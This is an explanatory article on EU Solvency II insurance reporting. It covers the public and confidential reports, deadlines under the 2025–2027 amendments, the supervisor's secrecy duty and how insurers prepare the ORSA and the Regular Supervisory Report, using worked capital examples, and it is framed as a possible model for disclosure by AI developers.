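# Layered risk reporting in Solvency II and its use as a model for frontier AI developers

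## What insurers report under Solvency II, and to whom

Solvency II is the European Union's framework for supervising insurance companies. It took effect on 1 January 2016 and, according to LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II*, covers capital requirements, authorisation, corporate governance, risk management, supervisory reporting and public disclosure. Insurers manage around EUR 10 trillion in assets, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026). Each insurer describes its risks several times, in separate reports to the public and to its national supervisor, the authority that oversees its finances and risk management. Insurers have reported this way for a decade, and companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar choice about what to tell a government and what to tell the public.

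### What an insurer promises, and how the rules measure whether it can pay

A customer pays an insurer a premium today, and the insurer promises to pay out later, sometimes decades later, if the house burns down or, in life insurance, when the customer dies or retires. Meanwhile the insurer holds and invests the money, and the customer has almost no way of telling whether enough will be left to pay the claim. The insurer itself may not notice a problem for years, because a firm that charges too little still takes in plenty of cash at first and only faces the shortfall when claims arrive. Customers cannot always leave, because someone who has fallen ill since buying a policy may find no other company willing to cover them. These are reasons to have an authority check, well before claims fall due, that the insurer will be able to pay them.

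Practitioners sort the rules into three pillars. Pillar 1 covers how an insurer values what it owns and owes, and how much capital it must hold on top. Pillar 2 covers governance, including the board, the risk management and audit functions, the supervisor's review of all these, and the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which the insurer analyses its own risks and the capital they require. Pillar 3 covers reporting. The division is a convenience, and a report can involve more than one pillar. For instance, the ORSA belongs to Pillar 2, but the insurer must also report its results to the supervisor.

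Four quantities from Pillar 1 appear in nearly every report. *Technical provisions* are the value an insurer puts on its obligations to policyholders. They combine a best estimate (the probability-weighted average of future payments, in today's money) and a risk margin, which reflects what it would cost another company to hold capital against those obligations if it took them over. *Own funds* are the capital available to absorb losses, mainly the excess of assets over liabilities. The *Solvency Capital Requirement* (SCR) is the capital an insurer must hold to absorb significant unforeseen losses over one year. Article 101 of the 2009 Directive sets it at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent, so if the calculation is right, losses should exceed it in about one year out of 200. The *Minimum Capital Requirement* (MCR) is lower than the SCR and is the level below which own funds should never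 fall.

Take an insurer with assets of 1,000 (in millions of euros, say), technical provisions of 800 and other liabilities of 50. Its SCR is 100 and its MCR is 40. Then:

- own funds = 1,000 − 800 − 50 = 150
- SCR ratio = 150 / 100 = 150 per cent
- MCR ratio = 150 / 40 = 375 per cent

In practice the rules also grade capital by quality and limit how much of the weaker kinds counts towards each requirement, so the two ratios can have different numerators. If the insurer then loses 60 and its requirements stay the same, its own funds drop to 90, which is 90 per cent of the SCR and 225 per cent of the MCR. The insurer still owns more than it owes and still pays its claims, but it has breached the SCR and must give the supervisor a recovery plan. Breaching the MCR is much more serious, and an insurer that does so can lose its licence.

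The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of 800. If the true value of the obligations is 5 per cent higher, own funds are 110 and the ratio is 110 per cent, not 150 per cent. A supervisor therefore learns rather little from the ratio alone. It also needs the underlying assumptions, which make up a large part of what insurers report to it.

### The four elements of Article 304

Article 304 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35 lists what an insurer must send its supervisor at regular intervals. The current wording appears in EIOPA's *Elements of the regular supervisory reporting*, a page in the online rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU body that coordinates the national supervisors. The list has four elements:

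1. the Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), the annual public report on the insurer's solvency;
2. the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR), a periodic narrative on business, governance, valuation, capital and risk;
3. the ORSA supervisory report, which gives the results of the insurer's own assessment;
4. the quantitative templates, standard data tables that the insurer fills in every year and, in a narrower version, every quarter.

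The first item on the list is the public report, the only layer the public sees. The supervisor receives it along with everything else, including any other published document the insurer refers to in it, and can therefore compare what an insurer has told its customers with what it has told the authority in confidence. Under the same article, a supervisor may also require, on a regular basis, information not on the list that was prepared under the board's responsibility or at its request.

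The table covers individual insurers; groups have some longer deadlines. "Board" stands for the insurer's administrative, management or supervisory body.

| Report | Audience | Purpose | Who approves it | Usual frequency | Deadline for financial year 2026 | Deadline for financial year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFCR | The public and the supervisor | Public account of solvency | Board | Yearly | 14 weeks after year-end | 18 weeks after year-end |
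| RSR | Supervisor only | Narrative for supervision, with plans and projections | Board | At least every three years | 14 weeks after year-end | 18 weeks after year-end |
| ORSA supervisory report | Supervisor only | Results of the insurer's own risk assessment | Board | Yearly, and after a significant change in risk profile | Two weeks after the assessment ends | No specific deadline in the amended rules |
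| Annual templates | Supervisor; some tables also public | Detailed data in standard form | Board | Yearly | 14 weeks after year-end | 16 weeks after year-end |
| Quarterly templates | Supervisor | Narrower set of data between annual reports | Board | Quarterly | Five weeks after quarter-end | Five weeks after quarter-end |

From 2027, small insurers with simple business may perform the ORSA only every two years and, with the supervisor's permission, submit the RSR as rarely as every five years. A supervisor may ask a larger insurer for its RSR more often than every three years.

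The consultancy Milliman points out that insurers have to draft the narrative reports and templates well before the deadline because the board must approve them, which leaves much less than 14 weeks for writing. Some countries require more. In Ireland, directors must also give the central bank statements on the accuracy of what they submit, and external auditors check parts of the reports.

In the text of Directive (EU) 2025/2 on EUR-Lex, a new Article 35b gives insurers 16 weeks to report annual information, five weeks for quarterly information and 18 weeks for the RSR. The rewritten Article 51 gives them 18 weeks for the SFCR. The deadline for the annual templates, the RSR and the SFCR was previously 14 weeks (Milliman briefing on the amended Directive). EIOPA completed its draft technical standards, which fix the design of the templates, in July 2026, and they then went to the Commission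 for approval, as MLex reported in *Final rules under insurance framework review issued by EU insurance regulator* (2026). The deadlines do not depend on that approval because the Directive itself sets them.

The 2026 amendment leaves the deadline for the ORSA supervisory report unclear. Article 312 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) allowed insurers two weeks from the end of the assessment to submit it. The amendment replaces that article with one on another subject, and the new Article 35b does not mention the ORSA report by name. The 16-week limit for annual information might apply, since Article 304 counts the report among the information due under Article 35. But that limit is hard to reconcile with an assessment that an insurer may finish in any month and must repeat without delay when its risks change significantly. An insurer planning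 its 2027 calendar would do well to ask its supervisor, and two weeks is the cautious assumption in the meantime.

### The four legal texts and their dates

Directive 2009/138/EC creates insurers' basic duties: to hold enough capital, assess their own risks, inform the supervisor and publish a report. Member states have to write it into national law. Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which the Commission adopted under powers conferred by the Directive, adds detail, including most of the required contents of each report. As a regulation, it applies to insurers directly.

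Directive (EU) 2025/2 amends the 2009 Directive. It entered into force on 28 January 2025, and member states have until 29 January 2027 to transpose it, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2025). The new Directive also excludes very small firms from the regime, broadly those with no more than EUR 15 million in yearly premiums and EUR 50 million in technical provisions. Delegated Regulation 2026/269, which the Commission adopted in October 2025, amends the 2015 Regulation and applies from 30 January 2027.

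All four elements of Article 304 remain after the change, but two are revised. The SFCR is split into one part for policyholders and another for market professionals. The RSR loses its compulsory summary and a good deal of narrative, because the European Commission considers that parts of it could duplicate the templates or the ORSA report without clear added value for supervision.

The deadlines for the RSR and the templates have moved from the delegated regulation to the Directive. The 18-week limit is therefore not in Article 312 of the amended regulation, where the old limit was.

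Whether the old or new rules govern a report depends on the date its figures refer to. An insurer with a calendar financial year writes its 2026 SFCR in early 2027, mostly after the new rules begin to apply on 30 January. EIOPA has confirmed, in an answer to a question on reporting, that the old rules still govern this report because its reference date is 31 December 2026. The 2026 SFCR is therefore a single document, due after 14 weeks, on 8 April 2027. The 2027 SFCR is the first in the new form and is due after 18 weeks, on 5 May 2028. Lowet (2025), in *Waiting for the European Single Access Point*, also expects the first reports of the new kind in the second quarter of 2028.

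Quarterly data move to the new format sooner, starting with the first quarter of 2027. Insurers will therefore use both formats that spring, filing their annual templates for 2026 in the old one by 8 April 2027 and their first quarterly templates in the new one by 5 May. According to Milliman, insurers had asked EIOPA to start the new format with the year-end 2026 figures to avoid running two systems side by side.

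Financial years that do not end in December need more care. EIOPA's *Q&A 3589* (2026), submitted in June 2026, concerns a financial year ending on 31 January 2027, one day after the new rules start to apply. Going by the reference date, the new rules would cover that year, but a firm in that position should follow EIOPA's answer rather than reason by analogy with firms whose year ends in December.

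In the new policyholder part, an insurer must show its solvency ratios for the current and previous years side by side. The first edition will compare 2027 with 2026, and the rules for calculating capital change between those dates. The European Commission expects the reform to increase insurers' capital in excess of the SCR. A lower cost-of-capital rate alone cuts the risk margin by about 21 per cent, which reduces technical provisions and increases own funds. An insurer whose business has not changed could well report a better ratio in 2028, and unless it explains why, its customers will probably credit the insurer for the improvement.

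### The supervisor's duty of professional secrecy

Insurers can be frank in the confidential reports because the law restricts what the people who read them may disclose. Article 64 of Directive 2009/138/EC imposes a duty of professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for a supervisory authority, and on the auditors and experts who act for it. They may not pass on confidential information they receive in their work, except in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't allow individual insurers to be identified. The rule does not cover criminal cases, and it allows some disclosure in civil or commercial proceedings once an insurer is bankrupt or in compulsory winding-up.

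Confidentiality matters most for information about the future. In the RSR, for example, an insurer has to tell the supervisor whether it plans to raise capital and whether it foresees a risk of breaching the SCR. If competitors or investors could read this, the insurer would have a strong reason to be as vague as the law allows. An early admission of weakness might also lead customers to cash in their policies and so bring about the trouble the insurer had predicted.

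Supervisors can still share information with other authorities. The 2009 Directive already allowed this with bodies such as central banks, and Directive 2025/2 (as published on EUR-Lex) adds some other channels. Supervisors may exchange information with their own country's tax authorities where national law permits, but if the information came from another member state, they need the express agreement of the authority that supplied it. They must also share their conclusions from insurers' ORSAs about risks to the wider economy with the national body responsible for those risks. Secrecy rules also no longer prevent the results of certain stress tests from being published.

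The duty of secrecy binds the supervisor and not the insurer, which may publish more about itself than the rules require. An insurer that falls below the MCR, or significantly below the SCR, must disclose the amount of the shortfall in its SFCR and explain the cause and the remedy, even if it has corrected the shortfall before the report is published. Secrecy does cover the period before a breach, when the supervisor may know that an insurer is weakening and policyholders do not. During that period, policyholders depend on the supervisor to act on what it has read.

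## Preparing the own risk assessment for the board and the supervisor

An insurer can be heading for a breach of its capital requirements long before its solvency ratio shows it. In the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), the insurer has to look for such problems itself and report its findings to its board and its supervisor. Article 45 of the 2009 Directive gives the assessment three parts. The insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other safeguards that its own risks call for. It tests whether it will keep complying with the capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions. It also assesses how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR. The same article makes the ORSA part of the insurer's business strategy, so the insurer must take the results into account in its decisions.

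EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since 1 January 2016, give more detail, and its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) adds an explanatory text. The guidelines are addressed to national supervisors, who must tell EIOPA whether they comply and give reasons if they do not. The guidelines focus on what the assessment should achieve and leave the method largely to the insurer. Even so, respondents to the consultation objected that EU law did not prescribe the documentation and stress tests that EIOPA wanted. EIOPA replied that an insurer cannot plan for future developments without analysing scenarios, and cannot prepare properly unless at least one scenario is highly unfavourable.

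Shorter guidelines will apply from 30 January 2027. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covered 13 sets, including the one on the ORSA. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, puts the proposed deletions at around 83 of the 294 guidelines in those sets. EIOPA does not intend to reduce what supervisors expect, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* for the second quarter of 2026. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose response Hadjistyllis summarises, warns that practice may be consistent today only because the guidelines exist. This is a fair concern, because supervisors could start to interpret the rules differently without a common text. The change matters less for an individual insurer, because the duties in Article 45 remain and it can keep following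 the 2015 guidelines with little risk.

### Identifying risks and estimating solvency needs

Before any calculations begin, the board approves a written ORSA policy that covers the methods, data standards, the frequency of stress tests and the events that would require an extra assessment. It also steers how staff carry out the work. EIOPA expects people from across the company to contribute.

Staff then list the material risks. The SCR covers only quantifiable risks over one year, but the ORSA must also cover others, such as damage to the insurer's reputation, a bad strategy or losses that build up over a decade. For each material risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it by other means such as reinsurance, or do both. Capital is of little use against some risks. For example, an insurer that has lost its customers' trust by mishandling claims needs better claims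 handling more than a bigger capital buffer, and the ORSA should describe that remedy and the reasons for choosing it.

From 30 January 2027, the new Article 45a of the Directive will require insurers to identify any material exposure to climate change and, where relevant, to assess how long-term climate scenarios would affect their business. The European Commission warns that data from past events may not capture climate trends sufficiently. An insurer that estimates storm losses from thirty years of claims could therefore underestimate its needs even if its arithmetic is correct.

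Next the insurer estimates the capital it needs, as a figure or a range. It may use simple stress tests or an elaborate economic model, and the model does not have to meet the standards for calculating the SCR. Some respondents to the consultation feared that the ORSA could overburden small and medium-sized insurers. EIOPA answered that, for those with simple risks, it did not want the estimate to be more complex than the SCR calculation. An insurer may also value its assets and liabilities differently from Solvency II if it explains why its approach suits its risks better and estimates the effect on the result. Without knowing that effect, a reader could not tell whether an insurer was safer or had only chosen a more favourable valuation.

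The insurer in the earlier example has own funds of 150, an SCR of 100 and an MCR of 40. To keep a good credit rating, it might plan for losses worse than the one-in-200-year loss behind the SCR and put its overall solvency needs at 130. Its own funds would then exceed its needs by only 20, compared with 50 over the SCR.

### Testing capital over the business plan

For the second part of the ORSA, the insurer projects its capital requirements and own funds over its whole business planning period. It has to consider the amount and quality of its own funds, and when it must repay any of them.

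Suppose the insurer's own funds of 150 include 20 of preference shares due for redemption in the third year. The insurer expects to retain profits of 5 a year and plans to grow quickly, which will raise its SCR. In the stress scenario, it loses 30 in the second year and everything else goes to plan.

| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 100 | 110 | 125 | 140 |
| Own funds as planned | 150 | 155 | 160 | 145 |
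| SCR ratio as planned | 150% | 141% | 128% | 104% |
| Own funds under stress | 150 | 155 | 130 | 115 |
| SCR ratio under stress | 150% | 141% | 104% | 82% |

The insurer never breaches the SCR if all goes well, but if it suffers the loss, it stays just above the SCR that year and falls well below it the next. The rules on own funds would normally stop a redemption that causes a breach, but even without the redemption, own funds of 135 would be only 96 per cent of the SCR. The growth is a larger problem than the redemption, and the board can still slow it down.

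Insurers also run reverse stress tests, which start from failure and work back to the events that could cause it. In all of these tests, insurers may account for management actions, such as cutting dividends or issuing shares, but EIOPA expects them to check whether those actions would work under stress. For example, an insurer that plans to raise capital after a market crash has to consider that other insurers may be trying to raise it at the same time.

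The actuarial function, the staff responsible for technical provisions, advises on whether the insurer will keep calculating them correctly and how uncertain the calculation is. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent error in the provisions reduced the ratio from 150 to 110 per cent. A board that looks only at stresses to the business plan could miss a bigger threat to the insurer's capital.

### Comparing the insurer's risks with the SCR's assumptions

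An insurer calculates its SCR either with the standard formula, a common method set out in the rules, or with an internal model that its supervisor has approved. The standard formula fits some insurers better than others. EIOPA has published the assumptions behind it, and insurers that use it have to compare these with their own business, risk by risk, including the assumed correlations between risks. They may begin with a qualitative analysis and stop there if it indicates no significant deviation. Otherwise they have to quantify the deviation.

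Suppose the formula gives the insurer a capital charge of 30 for flood, while its own analysis gives 45 because most of the houses it insures are in one river valley. The SCR is then too low, though by less than 15, because the formula assumes that not all risks occur at once. The insurer could buy more reinsurance or insure fewer houses in the valley. It could also seek approval to use an internal model, or its own parameters where the rules allow them.

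EIOPA considers it unlikely that an insurer can tell whether the formula fits by comparing its overall solvency needs with the SCR, because the two totals may rest on different confidence levels, time horizons or management actions. The insurer's 130 exceeds its SCR partly because it wants a good credit rating, a reason unrelated to its flood risk. Equal totals can also mislead. If the formula understates flood risk by 15 and overstates investment risk by 15, the errors may roughly cancel out, and the insurer will appear to match the formula even though two of the formula's assumptions are wrong.

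Insurers with an internal model have to give it an important role in the ORSA. They also need to assess any material risks the model leaves out, and how these interact with the risks it covers.

### The board's challenge and the record

The board then challenges the staff's results, questioning which risks they identified, how they assessed them, and whether the SCR's assumptions suit the company. It also gives instructions on what to do if certain risks materialise, and approves a capital plan with alternatives for adverse conditions. In an earlier report on the ORSA, EIOPA wrote that the ORSA enhances the board's responsibility not to take on more risk than the company's capital allows.

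The insurer has to document this challenge. A minute recording only that the board discussed and approved the ORSA is weak evidence that anyone challenged it. A better minute would record that a director doubted the growth forecast, staff reran the projection with slower growth, and the board changed the dividend as a result.

That minute belongs in the *record* of the assessment, the most detailed of the documents an ORSA produces. The record must enable a qualified third party to evaluate the work. EIOPA expects it to contain, among other things:

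- an analysis of each risk, and an explanation of how the insurer manages risks that it does not cover with capital;
- the methods, with a list of assumptions and the reasons for them, and an account of uncertainty in the data and parameters;
- overall solvency needs over one year and over a longer period;
- the conclusions on continuous compliance and on deviations from the SCR's assumptions;
- action plans, with the proposed timing of any steps to improve the insurer's finances.

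The *internal report* is for the board, which needs enough detail to make strategic decisions, and for relevant staff, who need enough to act on the results once the board has approved them. The third document, the *ORSA supervisory report*, goes to the supervisor and has its own list of required contents. In any of these documents, an insurer may refer to an existing document that contains the information instead of repeating it.

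### One document or two

EIOPA lets an insurer use its internal report as the ORSA supervisory report if the insurer considers the level of detail appropriate for supervisory purposes too. The report must still contain everything the law requires in a supervisory report.

A single document shows the supervisor what the directors saw when they made their decisions. It also removes the risk that two versions give different figures and saves work in the short time between the end of the assessment and the deadline.

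One argument for writing separate documents for the board and the supervisor is that they need different levels of detail. The CRO Forum (2012), a group of insurers' chief risk officers, considered the board and senior management the main audience of the ORSA report. Directors who have to choose between growth and a larger buffer may struggle to follow forty pages on correlations that a supervisor's actuaries want to read. A shared document may also give the board a less candid report, because staff who know that the supervisor will read every line may soften a criticism of the chief executive's favourite project.

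A separate internal version gives an insurer only limited protection from scrutiny, however, because the supervisor may ask for papers prepared for the board. Most insurers should probably write one main report for both readers and add a technical annex for the supervisor. An insurer that prefers two documents may vary the detail between them but should use the same figures, reference date and conclusions in both. If it tells the board that the growth plan is dangerous, for example, it should also tell the supervisor. It should keep a list of what it left out of the supervisory version and why.

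If supervisors approve, an insurance group can cover its own assessment and those of some or all of its subsidiaries in a *single ORSA document*. The group has to explain how each subsidiary's board took part and arrange the document so that supervisors can separate the individual assessments. A group ORSA also covers risks that no subsidiary would find by looking only at itself. For example, trouble in one company can spread to another, and capital in one country may not be available to cover losses elsewhere.

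### What Article 306 requires in the supervisory report

Article 306 of the Delegated Regulation lists four items, which EIOPA's online rulebook sets out in full on the page *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*. They would apply to the insurer in the example as follows.

1. *Results and conclusions.* The insurer reports both the figures and what it concludes from them. It would show the fall to 82 per cent of the SCR under stress and explain that the board has decided to slow growth. Risks without a figure, such as damage to reputation, belong here as well.
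2. *Methods and main assumptions.* The supervisor needs to know the expected profits and growth, the size and timing of the loss in the stress scenario, and the confidence level behind the estimate of 130. Otherwise it cannot tell whether 82 per cent is the result of a severe test or a mild one.
3. *Overall solvency needs, compared with the capital requirements and own funds.* Here the four numbers are 130 for overall needs, 100 for the SCR, 40 for the MCR and 150 for own funds. The insurer should explain the gap between 130 and 100, because a bare comparison invites the mistaken conclusion that the SCR is 30 too low.
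4. *Quantifiable risks that the SCR does not reflect.* A description is enough unless the insurer has found significant deviations, in which case it must quantify them. The flood risk goes here, with the figures of 45 and 30 and an estimate of the effect on the SCR as a whole.

Article 306 does not require insurers to report how the board challenged the assessment. A supervisory report can therefore be complete without the best evidence that the directors used the assessment. A supervisor who wants that evidence has to ask for the record of the board's challenge.

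### The regular cycle and extra assessments

The insurer decides when to perform its yearly ORSA. The reference date should normally be the same as for the SCR calculation, though another date is acceptable if the insurer's risks have not changed materially between the two dates.

From 2027, insurers that meet the criteria for small and non-complex firms will automatically have the option of a two-year cycle. Others with a simple business model can use the lighter rules if their supervisor approves, as Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* for the last quarter of 2025 explains. Article 327e of the amended Delegated Regulation covers the conditions for the lower frequency.

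Any significant change in the insurer's risks calls for an extra assessment immediately. EIOPA gives as examples:

- a new line of business;
- major changes to risk limits or reinsurance;
- changes to the internal model;
- the transfer of a portfolio;
- a major shift in the mix of assets.

External events such as a financial crisis or a new law can also trigger a new ORSA, and insurers should use their earlier stress tests to judge whether an event is serious enough. A policy that only requires a new ORSA after "significant changes" leaves the decision to people who may be busy with the crisis. It is safer to agree on a threshold beforehand, for example a fall of 25 percentage points in the SCR ratio.

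When the change is the insurer's own decision, such as buying a competitor or entering a new market, the insurer has to consider the effect on its risks and capital before it commits itself. It doesn't necessarily need a full ORSA for this and can estimate how the decision would change the results of the last one.

The insurer has two weeks to submit the supervisory report once the assessment counts as finished, though from 2027 this deadline is only a cautious assumption. The board's approval is the natural date to count from, since staff receive the results only after it. The insurer should have the report nearly finished by the meeting at which the board approves the assessment.

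### Whether an ORSA can lead to a higher capital requirement

Under Article 45, the ORSA is not used to calculate a capital requirement. An insurer with a legal requirement of 100 that estimates its own needs at 130 must still hold only 100, and the supervisor cannot simply turn the higher figure into a legal minimum. If a higher estimate automatically raised the requirement, every insurer would have a reason to estimate low.

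The supervisor can still raise the SCR with a *capital add-on*, but only in the exceptional circumstances listed in Article 37 of the Directive. One is that the insurer's risks deviate significantly from the assumptions behind the standard formula, and either the insurer is still developing an internal model or requiring one would be inappropriate or has not worked. Another is that the insurer's governance is too weak for it to identify and manage its risks properly, and other measures are unlikely to correct this in time. The supervisor must establish that the conditions hold and review the add-on at least once a year.

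An ORSA can supply evidence for either ground for an add-on. The fourth item of Article 306 bears on the first ground, so an insurer that reports a significant deviation may be helping to justify its own add-on. The incentive to be honest is therefore much weaker here than it is for overall solvency needs. An insurer that would rather not know can decide, after a short qualitative analysis, that the deviation is insignificant and leave it unquantified. This is risky, because a supervisor who later finds the omission may start to doubt the insurer's governance as well. Reporting the deviation together with a remedy is usually wiser. For example, a supervisor has less reason to demand extra capital for floods if the insurer has already bought reinsurance against them.

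### How to recognise a weak assessment

EIOPA warns that an insurer does not satisfy the ORSA requirement just by producing a report or filling in templates. Comparing approval dates is a good first check. If the board approved the business plan in October and the ORSA in December, and nothing in the plan changed, the assessment probably had no influence on it. An insurer that says the ORSA confirmed a sound plan should be able to name the results that would have led it to change the plan.

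The list of risks is worth comparing with the categories in the standard formula. If the two match item by item, staff have probably copied the categories without asking what else could go wrong. An estimate of overall solvency needs that equals the SCR is suspect for a similar reason. An insurer may use the standard formula as the baseline for its estimate, but it must show that the formula suits its risks.

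Stress tests in which the insurer always stays above its SCR are harder to judge, since a company with plenty of capital can survive severe shocks. A reader can compare the assumed losses with the worst year that the insurer or its competitors have experienced. The reverse stress test also helps, because it has to end in failure however much capital the insurer holds. If failure requires a wildly implausible combination of disasters, either the insurer is very strong or it did not look hard for a simpler way it could fail.

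Management actions, such as cutting dividends, selling assets and issuing new shares, can hide a bad result. If a report shows only the ratios after these actions, the reader learns little about how badly the stress hurt the insurer. The reader needs the ratio before the actions, the time each one would take, and some reason to think it would be possible in a crisis. Comparing the report with the previous year's also helps. If interest rates have moved and the insurer has entered a new market, but only the figures in the text have changed, the insurer has probably updated the document without repeating the assessment.

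## Preparing the Regular Supervisory Report

The ORSA supervisory report gives the results of one assessment. Supervisors also need to know how the insurer works and what it plans to do before they can judge how far to rely on those results. They learn this mainly from the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR), in which the insurer explains its plans, its internal weaknesses and the reasons behind its figures.

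Suppose the insurer in the earlier example earned 12 from underwriting (premiums minus claims and expenses) in one year and 4 in the next. The supervisor can find both figures in the templates, and the public can compare them in the SFCR. In the RSR, the insurer must also explain the fall and project its underwriting results over its business planning period. If a single storm caused the fall, the supervisor may have little to do. But if a competitor has forced the insurer to cut its prices, the results could stay poor for years, and the supervisor has good reason to look at the business plan.

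Articles 307, 308, 310 and 311 of the European Commission's amended Delegated Regulation list the contents of the report. Three of these end by requiring any other material information, so an insurer cannot treat the list as complete. Under Article 305, information is material if its omission or misstatement could influence the supervisor's decisions or judgement, so even a small loss can be material. An employee's theft of EUR 20,000 through a false claim hardly affects a company with EUR 1 billion in assets, but the supervisor may change its opinion of the company's controls if the employee could approve his own payments.

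EIOPA adds detail in its guidelines on reporting and disclosure. The 2015 guidelines remain in use until 30 January 2027, when the revised guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) take effect. EIOPA consulted on a draft in December 2025, in its *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines* (2025), and anyone using that draft should check each point against the final text.

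### Business plans and projections

Under Article 307, the insurer describes its business objectives, with its strategies and timeframes. It also describes the main trends that affect it, including its competitive position and any significant legal or regulatory issues. The insurer in the example could write that it intends to increase its premium income from home insurance by 40 per cent in three years by selling through a price comparison website, where two larger competitors charge about 5 per cent less. This is more specific than an aim of profitable growth, which almost any company could state. A supervisor could then ask whether the insurer will have to match its competitors' prices, and whether its premiums would still cover its claims.

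The insurer analyses its investment results by asset class and projects future results, stating its assumptions about interest rates, exchange rates and other market conditions. If it holds securitisations (investments backed by pools of loans), it explains how it manages their risks.

These projections must agree with the capital plan in the ORSA. In the example, the insurer expects to retain profits of 5 a year. If it projects profits of 12 after tax in the RSR, the supervisor will expect the other 7 to go to shareholders. Under the EIOPA draft, insurers would report the amounts paid to shareholders, so the supervisor could also compare past payments with the plan.

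Under a new Article 275b, EIOPA will use insurers' regular reports to inform the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council about dividends, share buy-backs and variable pay. Its first report is due by the end of 2028. The Commission wants insurers to put the capital that the reform frees up into productive investments, and it needs to know how much goes to shareholders and managers instead.

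### Pay, controls and audit findings

Article 308 covers governance, and much of the information it requires, such as details of pay, would embarrass an insurer if competitors or journalists could read it. The public can read the principles of the insurer's pay policy in the SFCR, while the RSR states what board members and other holders of key functions were entitled to that year, the reasons for any material change, and the relative importance of fixed and variable pay. The supervisor of the insurer in the example would want to know if the chief executive's bonus depended on premium growth, because growth threatens the company's capital.

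The 2015 guidelines also called for insurers to explain how their pay policy discourages excessive risk-taking. EIOPA proposed deleting this because it considered the law clear enough already. An insurer that pays bonuses for growth should probably explain them anyway.

For internal audit, the insurer summarises the material findings and recommendations that reached the board, the action it took on them, and any issues still outstanding. It also describes its plan for future audits and the reasons for choosing them. An entry for the insurer in the example might contain the following:

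- *Finding:* 8 per cent of the home policies in a sample had the wrong postcode, so the insurer could not measure its exposure to flood accurately.
- *Recommendation:* staff should check all addresses by September.
- *Action:* staff had checked two thirds of them by the end of the year.
- *Outstanding:* the remaining third, which includes most of the policies sold through agents.

A supervisor can connect this with other reports. In the ORSA, the insurer estimated that it needed capital of 45 for flood risk. If one address in twelve is wrong, that estimate is less certain than it looks.

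The insurer also reports material failures of its internal controls and material compliance problems. If it did not carry out planned compliance work, it has to explain why. For example, if the compliance team planned to check how agents sell life policies but dropped the check after two of its staff left, the supervisor learns that nobody has examined the sales and that the team is short of people.

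Article 308 partly fills a gap in the ORSA supervisory report, which does not have to show that the insurer's directors used the assessment. The article requires the insurer to describe in the RSR how it carries out the ORSA and how the ORSA fits into its decision-making. A well-written description may still conceal that the board approves every plan it sees. An insurer could make the description more credible by naming a change it made because of the ORSA, such as slowing its growth.

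The remaining governance items are shorter and include the main findings of the actuarial function, the names of the people responsible for key functions, and the insurer's outsourcing policy. The insurer must also explain how it checks the credit ratings it buys from rating agencies, since a wrong rating could make its investments look safer than they are.

### Checking past estimates

The supervisor knows from the templates that the insurer values its obligations at 800, but cannot tell from that figure whether the insurer estimates well. Under Article 310, the insurer therefore describes the most relevant assumptions behind its best estimate, how much the estimate would change if those assumptions changed, and the results of any *back-testing*, which means comparing earlier estimates with what happened.

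Suppose the best estimate makes up 760 of the 800. A year ago, the insurer expected to pay claims of 90 during the year on its existing policies, and it actually paid 99, which is 10 per cent more. If the whole best estimate is too low by the same proportion, then:

- the obligations are 76 higher (10 per cent of 760);
- own funds are 74 instead of 150;
- the SCR ratio is 74 per cent instead of 150 per cent, assuming that the SCR stays at 100.

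Claims vary by chance, so one bad year does not prove that the estimate is wrong. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence. If the insurer were equally likely to estimate too high or too low each year, and the years were independent, the chance of five underestimates in five years would be 1 in 32. The RSR should therefore give results for several years and separate the causes. A freak storm may explain one underestimate, but repair costs that rise faster than the insurer assumes will affect every later year too.

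Article 310 also covers *alternative valuation methods*, which insurers use for items that have no suitable market price, such as an unlisted company or an office building. The insurer must justify the method, state its assumptions, describe the uncertainty and compare its valuations with experience. If it valued a building at 30 and then sold it for 24, the supervisor may doubt the values of its other buildings.

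The EIOPA draft asks for a good deal more on technical provisions, including:

- the reasons for material changes in their level, especially changes in assumptions;
- material changes in lapse rates, meaning the share of customers who cancel their policies;
- the options and guarantees in the insurer's contracts, and how their importance is changing;
- simplified methods, with a reason why they suit the insurer's risks;
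- significant gaps in the data and the adjustments that staff made for them.

The wrong postcodes could belong both in the last item and among the audit findings. If so, the insurer should describe the problem once and refer to it from the other section.

### Capital plans and foreseeable breaches

Under Article 311, the insurer reports how it expects its own funds to develop over the planning period, including under stress, and whether it intends to repay any of its capital or raise more. The insurer in the example would report the 20 in preference shares due for redemption in the third year, their main terms, and its plans for replacing them. The supervisor has a duty to keep such plans secret.

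The insurer must also report any reasonably foreseeable risk that it will breach the SCR or the MCR, and how it plans to stay compliant. Under its original plan, the insurer in the example would have had 104 per cent of its SCR in the third year, or 82 per cent after a loss of 30. Its board has since decided to slow growth. The RSR should include both the original and revised projections so that the supervisor can judge how much difference the decision made.

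The insurer describes its current *risk concentrations* (large exposures to a single event, region or counterparty), those it expects to build up, and how it will manage them. It already insures too many houses in one river valley. If the website attracts more customers there, the concentration will grow even if the company never decides to increase it. The insurer also reports any new reinsurance it is considering, with the reasons and the expected effect.

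Reinsurance deserves close attention because an insurer can buy it mainly to reduce its SCR. The European Commission notes that some contracts cover only the extreme scenarios in the standard formula and give little or no protection against smaller, more likely losses. The amended rules let an insurer reduce its SCR only in proportion to the risk it transfers. Under the EIOPA draft, the insurer should report in the RSR whether its contracts meet this condition and how they affect its underwriting results.

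Three other parts of Article 311 concern capital that may prove less solid than it looks.

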